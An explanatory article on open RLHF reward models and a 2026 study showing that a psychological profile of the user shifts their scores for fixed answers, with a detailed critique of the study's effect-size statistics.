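# Why open reward models disagree about the same user, and what that means for choosing one in RLHF

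## Reward models and the user information they read

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, can give the same answer a different score when the prompt describes the person asking. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) found that a psychological profile of the user raised the scores of unchanged answers in one open reward model, ArmoRM, and lowered them in two others, a Skywork model and an older one from the OpenAssistant project.

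### From human choices to a trained model

Pre-training teaches a language model to continue text, but not necessarily to answer people well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to improve its answers. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides the usual procedure into three stages.

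Developers first collect preference pairs. They give a prompt to a language model, take two answers, and ask a person (or, often, another AI model) which is better. Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Next, they fit a reward model to the pairs. They usually start from an existing language model and replace its final layer, which would produce the next word, with a layer that produces a single number. Finally, the language model being trained, known as the policy, generates new answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring and adjustment then repeat with new answers from the updated policy.

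No person looks at most of the answers in that last stage; the reward model scores them in place of the annotators. If it has learned something from the pairs besides the quality of the answers, the policy can learn that too. In one familiar example, reward models that favor long answers have produced policies that write longer answers than necessary.

Developers also use reward models outside this loop. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mentions training data filtering and best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several answers to one prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

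### The Bradley-Terry formula

Annotators supply choices, but the reward model has to output numbers. The link between the two comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things by paired comparison. Write *x* for the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ for two answers, and *r* for the score. The probability that an annotator picks the first answer is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

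where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the annotator actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The size of the loss gradient for each score is one minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, almost three times as large. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes the scores.

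The model card (the page that accompanies the downloadable weights) for the 8-billion-parameter reward model from the AI developer Skywork gives an example. The prompt is an arithmetic problem about sharing apples. The correct answer, three apples each, scores 13.69, and a wrong answer of four and a half scores −9.19. By the formula, the chance that an annotator would prefer the wrong answer is about one in nine billion. The 27-billion-parameter model in the same series scores the two answers 0.56 and −8.5. Both models score the correct answer far higher than the wrong one, but their scores for it differ by about 13 points. Training does not correct this because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so the scores have no common zero from one prompt to the next.

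### How a description of the user gets into the prompt

The *x* in the formula usually contains more than a single question. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) let it span several turns of a conversation, as do Wang and colleagues. The reward model computes a single score from the answer and all the text before it. User context, meaning text that describes the user, can enter the input in three main ways.

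One is the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the conversation, which may include a profile of the customer. Another is stored memory, the facts about a user that an assistant with a memory feature saves from past conversations and inserts into later prompts. A reward model receives these facts as ordinary text, with no separate channel for them. The last is the conversation itself. A student may write that they have been stuck for hours and are starting to panic, and then, in the next message, ask the question the policy has to answer.

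The developer decides how much user information the reward model receives. If the developer shows a profile to the policy but removes it before scoring, the profile can affect the score only through the policy's answer. Skywork's model card for its newer V2 series, as reproduced in a mirrored copy, advises against including system prompts with the chat template. A developer who follows this advice must either move the profile into the user's turn or leave it out.

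In their experiment, Harry and colleagues placed a written profile card directly above the question, introduced by a sentence stating that the user had this profile. This format resembles a system prompt or a stored memory much more than something a user would disclose in conversation, where numerical scores for neuroticism and risk-taking would be unusual. A user who reveals the same anxiety in their own words gives the reward model quite different text, which may not have the same effect as the card.

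### The three reward models in the study

The study refers to its reward models only as DeBERTa-RM, Skywork-RM-8B and ArmoRM-8B, without version numbers. These names fit the releases in the table below. Skywork-RM-8B is probably Skywork's 2024 model, though that model has two versions and the company's 2025 series also includes 8-billion-parameter models.

| | OpenAssistant DeBERTa | Skywork-Reward 8B | ArmoRM 8B |
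|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Base model | DeBERTa-v3-large | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3 8B, by way of an earlier reward model |
| Training data | Four public sets of comparisons | 81,973 pairs from seven public datasets (about 77,000 in v0.2) | Ratings from eight datasets, then pairs from ten |
| Objective | Pairwise comparison | Bradley-Terry loss | Regression on 19 kinds of rating, then Bradley-Terry loss for the weights |
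| Input limit | 512 tokens, the usual window of the base model | None on the model card | 4,096 tokens in the card's sample code |
| Expected format | Question and answer as a pair of texts | Llama 3.1 chat template | Llama 3 chat template |

The OpenAssistant model is by far the smallest. *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, the card of a smaller model with the same purpose, lists it at 435 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of the other two. Unlike them, it is built on DeBERTa, an encoder, which analyzes finished text rather than writing it. Its training data came from early RLHF work, including comparisons of summaries, of answers to factual questions, and of helpful and harmless replies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the model on grade-school mathematics and found that it picked the correct solution over an incorrect one of ordinary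 length no more often than chance. When they made the correct solution wordier, the model picked it far more often. Its scores evidently depend on much besides the content of an answer, so it is not very surprising that they also respond to a profile card.

Skywork-Reward 8B is the simplest example of Bradley-Terry training. Liu and colleagues replaced the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a new layer that outputs a score, then trained the model on the preference pairs for two passes. They also tried seven alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss on their larger model, and none did better overall. The worst was a cross-entropy loss, which scored 87.6 on RewardBench, compared with 93.8 for Bradley-Terry. It was the only alternative that would have given the scores a fixed zero point, because it treats each answer separately and pushes chosen answers above zero and rejected answers below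 it.

Mathematics and coding make up almost two thirds of the largest component of the Skywork data, a group of synthetic datasets named Magpie. Prompts average 96 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), so a completed profile card alone is longer than a typical training prompt. Six of the seven datasets contain only single exchanges, with no earlier turns in which a user could have disclosed anything.

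ArmoRM labeled the Magpie pairs. It scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected answers. The 59,539 Magpie pairs make up 73% of the total. Version 0.2 dropped 4,957 of them because their prompts overlapped with RewardBench, which lowered their share to 71%. The Skywork model therefore learned mostly from ArmoRM's rankings, but the profile cards moved the two models' scores in opposite directions. This is possible because a ranking of answers to one prompt doesn't show whether ArmoRM scores that prompt's answers high or low as a group.

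### Did ArmoRM learn from ratings?

ArmoRM stands for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, but it learned only partly from absolute ratings. Wang and colleagues built it in three layers, two of which come from comparisons, the kind of data the other two models learned from.

The bottom layer is the network that reads the text. Wang and colleagues took its parameters from an existing Llama-3 8B reward model with Bradley-Terry training and froze them. On top of this network they fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. They trained this layer on absolute grades, which human annotators or GPT-4 had given each answer on a fixed scale, and rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1. They used grades because comparisons lose information. A pair of answers graded 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair graded 2 and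 3.

The third layer is a small network, the gate, that sets how much each of the 19 ratings counts toward the final score. It takes in only the prompt and outputs 19 weights that sum to 1. Safety should get a large weight when a request might draw out something dangerous and a small one when the prompt is a mathematics question. Before the weighting, a correction subtracts part of the verbosity rating from the others, because most of the ratings rose with length. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The additions raised the RewardBench score from the underlying reward model's 83.6 to 89.0.

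User context is part of the prompt, so it can change the gate's weights, and therefore the score, even if all 19 ratings stay the same. Skywork has a single scoring layer and no such gate. The gate's weights do not always make sense to a human reader. In an example from Wang, Xiong and colleagues' model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the gate gives the largest weight to the complexity of computer code.

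ArmoRM's final scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gate's training multiplies them by a scaling factor, initially 100, before they enter the Bradley-Terry formula. At that value, a gap of 0.01 between two ArmoRM scores is equivalent to a gap of 1 between two Skywork scores, and both give the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred. Consistent with this, *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for inspecting reward models, reports average gaps between paired answers of 4 to 10 points for Skywork v0.2 and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A half-point shift that would be minor for Skywork would therefore be very large for ArmoRM.

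### Formats and limits

The sample code for both 8-billion-parameter models passes the question and answer through a chat template, which inserts special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In their appendix, Harry and colleagues print a format that instead uses plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, with the profile card above the first label and outside either turn. They do not say whether they also wrapped this text in each model's template. If they did not, the Skywork and ArmoRM scores come from input unlike anything in those models' training, with or without a card.

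Long inputs can also cause problems. ArmoRM's sample code truncates input to 4,096 tokens, by default from the end, where the answer is. A profile card and a short answer fit easily, but a long conversation with stored memories may not, and the reward model would then score an answer with its ending missing. The DeBERTa model's window is only 512 tokens, so a full profile card can leave too little room for a long answer.

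### What has replaced them

All three models date from before 2025. *Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025)* introduced a successor series, and its Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked first in Malik and colleagues' results on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the original benchmark. It scored 84.1, against 73.1 for the first Skywork 8B model. Fein and colleagues still ranked it first in 2026. Other open models near the top were Contextual AI's LMUnit, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and a 70-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored between 76 and 82. The OpenAssistant model scored 32.0 on the same test, where random guessing gets about 25 on most parts.

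RewardBench 2 covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. It does not test whether adding a description of the user changes the score of a fixed answer, so a high rank on it does not indicate how a model will respond to such a description.

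## The same answers scored for six kinds of user by three reward models

Harry and colleagues ran that test on 127 questions, each with one fixed answer. Three reward models each scored every answer seven times, once with no information about the user and once with each of six psychological profiles. Because the answers never changed, any difference between a model's seven scores for an answer came from the text about the user. The study first appeared in January 2026, and the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics published it that July.

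### Six profiles from Reddit posts

The profiles come from Chameleon, a dataset that Harry and colleagues built from an archive of about 3.8 million Reddit posts. They chose 1,667 users who had posted in at least three communities and took three posts from each user, 5,001 in all. They wanted to see how differently a person comes across in, say, a forum about depression and one about personal finance. They call whatever stays the same across a person's posts a trait and whatever changes with the setting a state.

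The Reddit users had not filled in a personality questionnaire, so GPT-4o answered 171 questionnaire items as though it had written each post. It did this twice per post, once using one program's counts of emotional and social words, and once using telling passages picked out by another program, which also ran on GPT-4o. Each set of answers gave 26 scores for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Harry and colleagues put the two sets of scores on a common scale, averaged them, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the posts into six groups.

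| Profile | Typical features |
|---|---|
| Distressed-Vulnerable | Anxious and unsure of themselves; want reassurance and avoid risk |
| Driven-Assertive | Calm and ambitious; want concrete steps |
| Self-Actualized | Independent and curious; care more about meaning than rewards |
| Supportive-Conventional | Cooperative; value harmony and tradition |
| Nonconformist-Skeptical | Question authority and other people's assumptions |
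| Risk-Seeking-Detached | Look for novelty and thrills; less interested in closeness to others |

Nearly 95% of the users had posts in at least two of the groups, so a profile describes how someone sounded in one post more than what kind of person they are.

The accuracy of the scores is doubtful even for a single post. When the two methods rated the same post on the same scale, their scores correlated at only 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues attribute this to calibration, but a correlation doesn't change when one method gives higher or more spread-out scores than the other. They also found that 72% to 74% of the variation in scores was within people, and took this as evidence that states outweigh traits. Harry and Feng (2026) note in *Personas Are Not People*, a follow-up on simulated survey respondents, that this figure still includes measurement noise.

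These doubts matter less for the reward models, which read only the text of a card and would give the same score whether or not it described a real person.

### What the profile card contains

A profile card gives five personality scores, each with a short description in brackets. Below them are the person's top three values, several motivation scores, and scores for six kinds of risk, from gambling to social risk. These are some of the entries on three of the cards:

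| Entry | Distressed-Vulnerable | Driven-Assertive | Self-Actualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism (1 to 5) | 4.25, high anxiety | 2.88, stable | 4.00, emotionally sensitive |
| Extraversion (1 to 5) | 2.62, reserved, withdrawn | 3.50, confident | 3.69, engaged |
| Feeling of competence (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Highest value (−1 to 7) | Universalism and benevolence, 4.50 | Achievement and self-direction, 5.25 | Self-direction, 6.00 |
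| Investment risk (1 to 7) | 2.38 | 3.88 | 3.88 |

The Self-Actualized card scores high on neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and distress. This is surprising because Harry and colleagues describe that group as psychologically secure. Their own rules require the high-anxiety description for a score of 3.8 or more.

The mismatch may come from how the cards were made, but two of the study's appendices give contradictory accounts of this. In one, each card is derived from the average of its group. In the other, the cards are the profiles of six real users, chosen as good examples, and specifically not averages. If the second account is right, the Self-Actualized card may belong to a rather anxious member of a calm group.

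The card template ends with three lines of "behavioral guidance" covering emotional expression, communication style and advice on decisions. These lines make sense in another experiment in the same study, where a language model had to play the person on the card. In the reward-model test they complicate the scores, because GPT-4o wrote the answers without seeing any guidance. A reward model that has learned to prefer answers that follow the prompt might score an answer lower for ignoring these lines, and that drop would have little to do with the user's state of mind. The six completed cards that Harry and colleagues print omit the guidance, so it is hard to judge how much it sounded like an instruction.

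### 127 questions with one answer each

Of the 127 questions, 77 came from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions about political, social and ethical opinions. Some are statements to agree or disagree with, such as "On the whole, family life suffers when women work full time." Harry and colleagues wrote the other 50, which are everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that their new haircut looks bad or whether to lend money to relatives who may not pay it back.

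The dilemmas have no single correct answer, and Harry and colleagues designed them so that good advice would depend on who was asking. This works better for some dilemmas than for others. An anxious person and a confident one may well need different advice about confronting a friend, but probably not about using a phone during a movie.

GPT-4o wrote one answer to each question with no profile in its prompt. In the six profile conditions, the reward model's input began with "The user has this psychological profile:", followed by the card, the question and the answer. In the seventh condition, the baseline, the input contained only the question and the answer. Each reward model produced 889 scores across the seven conditions.

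Harry and colleagues judge the results by a principle they call state-invariance. They compare it to teaching: a good teacher adapts to a struggling student, but an inspector should not mark the teacher down for having one. For a question *q*, a fixed answer *y* and any two profiles *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ, the score *r* should satisfy

$$r(y \mid q, a_i) = r(y \mid q, a_j)$$

Whether a reward model should meet this standard is debatable, especially for questions designed so that the best answer depends on the user.

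### The score shifts

A score shift is how much the score of the same answer changes when user context is added or altered. Harry and colleagues report the average shift from the baseline as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two average scores by a standard deviation. A conversion like this is needed because ArmoRM and Skywork score on such different scales. The table gives all 18 values and the neuroticism score printed on each card.

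| Profile | Neuroticism on the card | ArmoRM | DeBERTa | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed-Vulnerable | 4.25 | +0.76 | −1.08 | −1.12 |
| Self-Actualized | 4.00 | +0.77 | −0.91 | −1.09 |
| Nonconformist-Skeptical | 3.69 | +0.71 | −0.89 | −1.07 |
| Risk-Seeking-Detached | 3.39 | +0.61 | −1.16 | −1.12 |
| Supportive-Conventional | 3.25 | +0.58 | −0.90 | −1.02 |
| Driven-Assertive | 2.88 | +0.31 | −1.11 | −1.02 |

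All six user profiles raised ArmoRM's average score and lowered the other two models' averages. Whether the average rose or fell therefore depended on the reward model, not on which user the profile described.

The shifts are large by the usual conventions, though somewhat smaller than Harry and colleagues suggest in the study's main text, where they summarize the effects in all three models as *d* above 1.0. In absolute value, all six of Skywork's effects and three of DeBERTa's exceed 1.0, but ArmoRM's largest is 0.77.

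### Any profile or a vulnerable one?

Harry and colleagues focus on the distressed user, whom they describe as "maximally favored by one model and maximally penalized by another". The table only roughly supports this. ArmoRM's highest value is for the Self-Actualized profile, by 0.01. Skywork's lowest value is shared by the distressed user and the thrill-seeker, and DeBERTa's lowest is for the thrill-seeker alone.

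A more serious problem is that the distressed user's prompt differs from the baseline in two ways, since it adds a profile card and that card describes someone in distress. Finding out what the distress contributes requires comparing the distressed card with another card. The Driven-Assertive card is the natural choice because it describes a calm and confident person in the same format.

| | ArmoRM | DeBERTa | Skywork |
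|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six profiles | +0.62 | −1.01 | −1.07 |
| Gap between highest and lowest profile | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Distressed minus driven | +0.45 | +0.03 | −0.10 |

(Subtracting one *d* from another is only meaningful if both use the same standard deviation, which the study does not specify.)

Adding a card lowered Skywork's scores by between 1.02 and 1.12 standard deviations, whether the card described an anxious person, an ambitious one or a pillar of the community. Scores fell slightly more for the distressed user than for the driven user, but the gap is less than a tenth of the total drop. For DeBERTa the gap is close to zero and has the opposite sign. Harry and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so there is no good reason to treat either gap as meaningful.

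Each model has seven average scores, one for each condition, and some of the variation among them comes from the gap between the baseline and the average card. This gap accounts for 99% of the variation in Skywork's averages, 92% in DeBERTa's and 69% in ArmoRM's, so the content of the card could explain a much larger share in ArmoRM. These percentages are calculated from the published *d* values, on the assumption that each model's values share a standard deviation.

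The state-invariance equation compares one profile with another. Despite its large negative values, Skywork comes closest of the three models to satisfying the equation on average, though shifts on individual questions could still cancel out. The negative values come from comparing profiles with a prompt that has no profile.

ArmoRM is the only model with a sizable difference between the distressed and driven users. Most of that difference comes from the driven user's unusually low value. The distressed user's value is only 0.09 above the average of the other four profiles. Saying that ArmoRM gives driven users a smaller bonus is therefore about as accurate as saying that it favors distressed ones.

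However, ArmoRM's values fall almost exactly in order of the neuroticism scores on the cards, a pattern that Harry and colleagues do not mention. The only exception is the 0.01 difference between the top two. This pattern would explain why the Self-Actualized profile ranks so high, since its card has the second-highest neuroticism score of the six. Low confidence seems a less likely explanation, because the Distressed-Vulnerable and Self-Actualized cards are far apart on competence (2.5 and 5.2) but have nearly the same shift. DeBERTa's values do not follow the neuroticism scores, and Skywork's vary too little to tell. Six cards that differ in dozens of ways can't establish a cause, but the idea would be easy to test by changing only the neuroticism entry on a single card.

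### Opinion questions and dilemmas

Harry and colleagues also report eta squared for each of the two sets of questions. Eta squared is the share of all variation in scores that the condition accounts for.

| Questions | ArmoRM | DeBERTa | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 opinion items | .028 | .229 | .062 |
| 50 dilemmas | .222 | .603 | .382 |

The shares run from about 3% to 60%. The main text gives a range of 7% to 30%, which may cover both sets of questions combined, but Harry and colleagues do not explain it. All six results are statistically significant, and the weakest is ArmoRM's on the opinion items (*p* = .020).

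In every model, the condition explains far more of the variation on the dilemmas. Harry and colleagues take this as confirmation that the dilemmas are a good way to reveal how reward models treat different users. But the result may be partly because the dilemmas are mostly short and similar in form. Their scores may vary less to begin with, so the same shift would make up a larger share of the total variation.

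Eta squared also can't separate the effect of having a card from the effect of what is on it, because the seven conditions include the no-card baseline. DeBERTa has the highest eta squared in both sets of questions, yet its score shifts for the distressed and driven users are almost identical.

### What the design lacks

The lack of a neutral card is probably the reward-model test's most important limitation for interpreting the table. The limitations that Harry and colleagues list all concern the Reddit data and the profiles drawn from it. Every profile card describes a person, but it also adds headings, numbers and psychological terms to the prompt. A card of the same length and format with average scores throughout would show how much of the shift comes from the added text itself, as would an equally long passage about something irrelevant, such as the user's phone. If Skywork's scores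 also fell by a standard deviation after the irrelevant passage, the user's psychology would not explain the drop.

Each kind of user is also represented by a single card, so the difference between the distressed and driven users is a difference between two pieces of text. Another pair of cards from the same groups might give a different result. Chameleon contains 5,001 profiles, so more cards could have been made.

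The lack of a second answer to each question matters most for training. With only one answer, the study can't show whether a card would move all the answers' scores by the same amount or change which answer scores highest.

No one judged whether GPT-4o's answers suited the users on the cards, either, so a lower score for a distressed user may be correct. Harry and colleagues write that such users benefit more from gentle support than from direct action steps, and an answer written for nobody in particular may not offer that support. Human ratings could have shown whether the answers were worse for this group. But they would have been unlikely to justify Skywork's scores as a whole, because the drop is nearly as large for driven users, who supposedly want the direct advice that distressed users don't.

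Harry and colleagues did not train a policy with any of the three reward models, so readers have to infer any effect on training from the scores.

### The conclusion about RLHF

Harry and colleagues conclude that a policy trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritize vulnerable users, while one trained with Skywork would learn to deprioritize them. Developers would cause either outcome unintentionally by choosing a reward model, probably for reasons such as its benchmark rank, and they might well not notice.

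This worry is reasonable, because a reward model that responds so strongly to a description of the user could plausibly teach a policy to treat users differently, and common benchmarks wouldn't reveal it. But a policy does not choose which users to serve, so deprioritizing vulnerable users would have to mean writing worse answers for them. A policy would learn to do that only if the reward model preferred worse answers when the prompt describes someone vulnerable. The study shows that the score of a single answer changes with the description of the user. To support its conclusion, it would also need to show that the preference between answers changes.

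A lower score after adding a card does not in itself predict that the user will dislike the answer, because adding a card creates a new prompt and Skywork's scores have no common zero across prompts. Harry and colleagues read too much into the scores when they also interpret the two models' opposite directions as contradictory predictions about whether vulnerable users will like the answer.

In the role-playing experiment, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered the same 127 questions under the same seven conditions. Harry and colleagues measured how similar the answers were in meaning and found averages between 0.77 and 0.85, where 1 is identical. Adding a card moved the answers away from the baseline by about 0.21, but the choice of card made no statistically significant difference (*p* = .054). They call this state-blindness and suggest that inconsistent reward models may be a cause,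 since RLHF can't teach a policy to adapt to users if the reward signal is inconsistent.

The experiment only weakly supports this, because the prompt told each model to answer as the person on the card. When Llama-3.1-8B received the distressed card and a statement about military strength, its answer expressed worry about overthinking the question. This imitates an anxious person reasonably well, but it is little evidence of how the model would help one. The proposed cause also depends on a disagreement between reward models, which a policy trained with only one of them would never encounter. Within each of the three models, the direction was the same for all six profiles.

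## How the effect sizes are computed and what they can compare

Harry and colleagues report two effect sizes that are common in psychology, Cohen's *d* and eta squared. These are harder to interpret in the reward-model test because the models score answers, whereas psychologists usually score people.

### Why raw scores are not comparable

Suppose someone rewrote all of a reward model's scores like this:

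$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

The number *a* changes the size of a point, and *b*(*x*) raises or lowers the scores of all answers to prompt *x* by the same amount. Neither changes the order of the answers to a prompt. Bradley-Terry training does not constrain *b*(*x*), so the scores have no common zero across prompts. The training loss does depend on *a*, but the size of a point still varies widely between finished models.

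Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) give an extreme example in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They took sentences about 60 occupations, such as "The technician told the customer that she could pay with cash," and changed only the pronoun. Then they measured how differently five reward models scored the female and male versions. The percentages below are converted from their published log-odds.

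| Reward model | Average gap per occupation, in points | Pairs in which the female version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 26.975 | 65% |
| Skywork 8B (v0.2) | 1.253 | 27% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 0.293 | 47% |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.072 | 60% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.002 | 51% |

Eurus's gap in points is more than 10,000 times ArmoRM's and over 20 times Skywork's. But Skywork has the most lopsided preferences of the five models, scoring the female version higher in only about a quarter of the pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore compare models only on measures that don't depend on the scale of the scores, such as how often a model scores one version higher.

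Another approach is to put every model's scores on a common scale first. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how chatbots refuse requests, did this by subtracting each reward model's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores. This removes *a* and any offset that is the same for all prompts. Neither this method nor Cohen's *d* removes an offset that varies from prompt to prompt.

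### Two versions of Cohen's d

The usual divisor in Cohen's *d* is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of both sets of scores. With the same number of scores in each set, the formula is

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{card}} - M_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad S_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{S_{\text{card}}^2 + S_{\text{base}}^2}{2}}$$

where *M* is the average score in a condition and *S* is its standard deviation.

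This version treats the two sets of scores as if they belonged to different answers. In the reward-model test, however, each answer has one score with the card and one without. A paired version, *d*_z, makes use of this. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist after whom the measure is named, described it in his 1988 textbook on statistical power. It starts from the shift in each answer's score and divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts:

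$$d_z = \frac{M_{\text{shift}}}{S_{\text{shift}}}$$

If the scores have the same spread with and without the card, the two versions are related by

$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the answers' baseline scores and their scores with the card. When *r* is 0.5, the two versions are equal. When *r* is 0.9, *d*_z is 2.2 times as large as *d*, and when *r* is 0.99 it is seven times as large. (Readers who look this up should be careful. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2018), in *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I*, print the conversion upside down, while the documentation for easystats, a collection of packages for the statistical language R, has it the right way round.)

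Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, shows the difference with invented ratings of two movies. The first movie averages 8.7 and the second 7.7, with ten ratings each. The same ratings give a *d* of 1.13 if they came from 20 different people, and a *d*_z of 1.50 if ten people each rated both movies. Lakens generally recommends a version that ignores the pairing, so that readers can compare studies with different designs. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau recommend the pooled standard deviation for both designs, for the same reason.

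Harry and colleagues call their effect size Cohen's *d* but do not state which version they used, and many researchers and programs use that label for both. According to a document from the University of Geneva, almost all R packages with a function for Cohen's *d* report *d*_z for paired data. In *Five different “Cohen’s d” statistics for within-subject designs*, Westfall calculated five versions from one set of reaction times and got values from 0.25 to 1.91. He writes that he usually can't tell which version a paper reports for a paired design.

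The same published number means different things under the two versions. If the shifts are normally distributed, Skywork's −1.12 for the distressed user means that about 87% of the answers lost points if it is a *d*_z, and more than 99% did if it is a pooled *d* and the correlation is 0.9. The sign is the same either way, because both divisors are positive.

### Five answers that all lose three points

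An example shows what *d* does and does not measure. Five questions have one answer each, and a profile card lowers every answer's score by exactly three points.

| Question | Baseline | With the card | Score shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Average | 3.4 | 0.4 | −3 |
| Standard deviation | 5.08 | 5.08 | 0 |

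The pooled standard deviation is 5.08, so *d* is −3 / 5.08, or −0.59. Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, which would make this a medium effect. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and advises comparing an effect with others in the same literature, but the literature on user context and reward models is still very small. The paired version, *d*_z, has no finite value here because it divides by the standard deviation of the shifts, which is zero. If the shifts differed very slightly, *d*_z would be very large.

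Suppose each question had several answers and the card lowered all their scores by three points. The ranking of the answers would stay the same. The whole shift would be a prompt offset, the part that all answers to a prompt have in common. A *d* of −0.59, or of any other size, can therefore occur without any change in which answers the reward model prefers.

The value of *d* also depends on which questions are chosen. If the baseline scores were 6.7, 3.7, 1.7, 0.2 and 4.7, their average would still be 3.4, but their spread would be half as wide. The card would still lower every answer's score by three points, but *d* would double to −1.18, changing the effect from medium to large.

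In psychology, dividing by the spread between people often makes sense. If a training course raises test scores by half a standard deviation, the gain is half of a typical difference between people. The spread between a reward model's scores for different questions is harder to interpret, because it comes partly from how good the answers are and partly from the offsets *b*(*x*). The difference between the two averages also includes these offsets, since a prompt with a card has its own offset.

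So even the sign of *d* can change while every preference stays the same. If we add six points to every score whose prompt contains a card in the five-answer example, the average shift becomes +3 and *d* becomes +0.59, but the Bradley-Terry loss and the ranking of the answers to each prompt don't change. Two reward models with opposite signs of *d* could therefore agree completely about which answer is better for each user. We can't tell from Cohen's *d* whether ArmoRM and Skywork do.

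### Eta squared

Eta squared compares all seven conditions at once. It is computed from two sums of squares, which measure variation. The condition sum of squares adds up the squared difference between each condition's average and the overall average, counted once for every score in that condition. The total sum of squares adds up the squared difference between each individual score and the overall average.

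$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{condition}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

In the example, the averages of the two conditions each lie 1.5 points from the overall average of 1.9. The sum of squares for the condition is 10 × 1.5², or 22.5, and the total is 228.9, so eta squared is 9.8%. With the narrower set of questions, the total falls to 74.1 and eta squared rises to 30%. Like *d*, eta squared can triple without any change in what the card does. It also has no sign, so it can't show whether a card raised or lowered the scores.

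Like *d*_z, partial eta squared leaves out the stable differences between questions, so it is usually larger than eta squared. For Lakens's movie ratings, eta squared is .26 and partial eta squared for paired ratings is .71. For the five answers, partial eta squared would be 100%, because only the card changes any answer's score.

Harry and colleagues seem to have ignored the pairing when they calculated eta squared. For ArmoRM on the 77 opinion items, they report an eta squared of .028 and a *p*-value of .020. An ordinary analysis of variance, which treats the 539 scores as if each belonged to a different answer, gives an *F* of about 2.55 with 6 and 532 degrees of freedom, which matches that *p*-value. A paired analysis with a partial eta squared of .028 would give a *p*-value of about .04. They may also have ignored the pairing when they calculated *d*, which would make it the pooled version,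 but this is only a guess.

### Could the opposite signs be noise?

The study tested 127 questions, and another 127 would have given somewhat different averages. A standard approximation in Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau's review makes it possible to estimate the missing confidence intervals for *d*. For two independent sets of *n* scores, the standard error is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} + \frac{d^2}{4n}}$$

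and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The results for the distressed user are as follows:

| Reward model | *d* | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | 0.51 to 1.01 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.34 to −0.82 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.38 to −0.86 |

For every profile, ArmoRM's interval is far from the other two, and none of the 18 intervals includes zero. The closest to zero is ArmoRM's for the driven user, which runs from 0.06 to 0.56 around a value of +0.31. The opposite signs are therefore not sampling noise. With the same cards and similar questions, ArmoRM's average would almost certainly rise again and the other two would fall.

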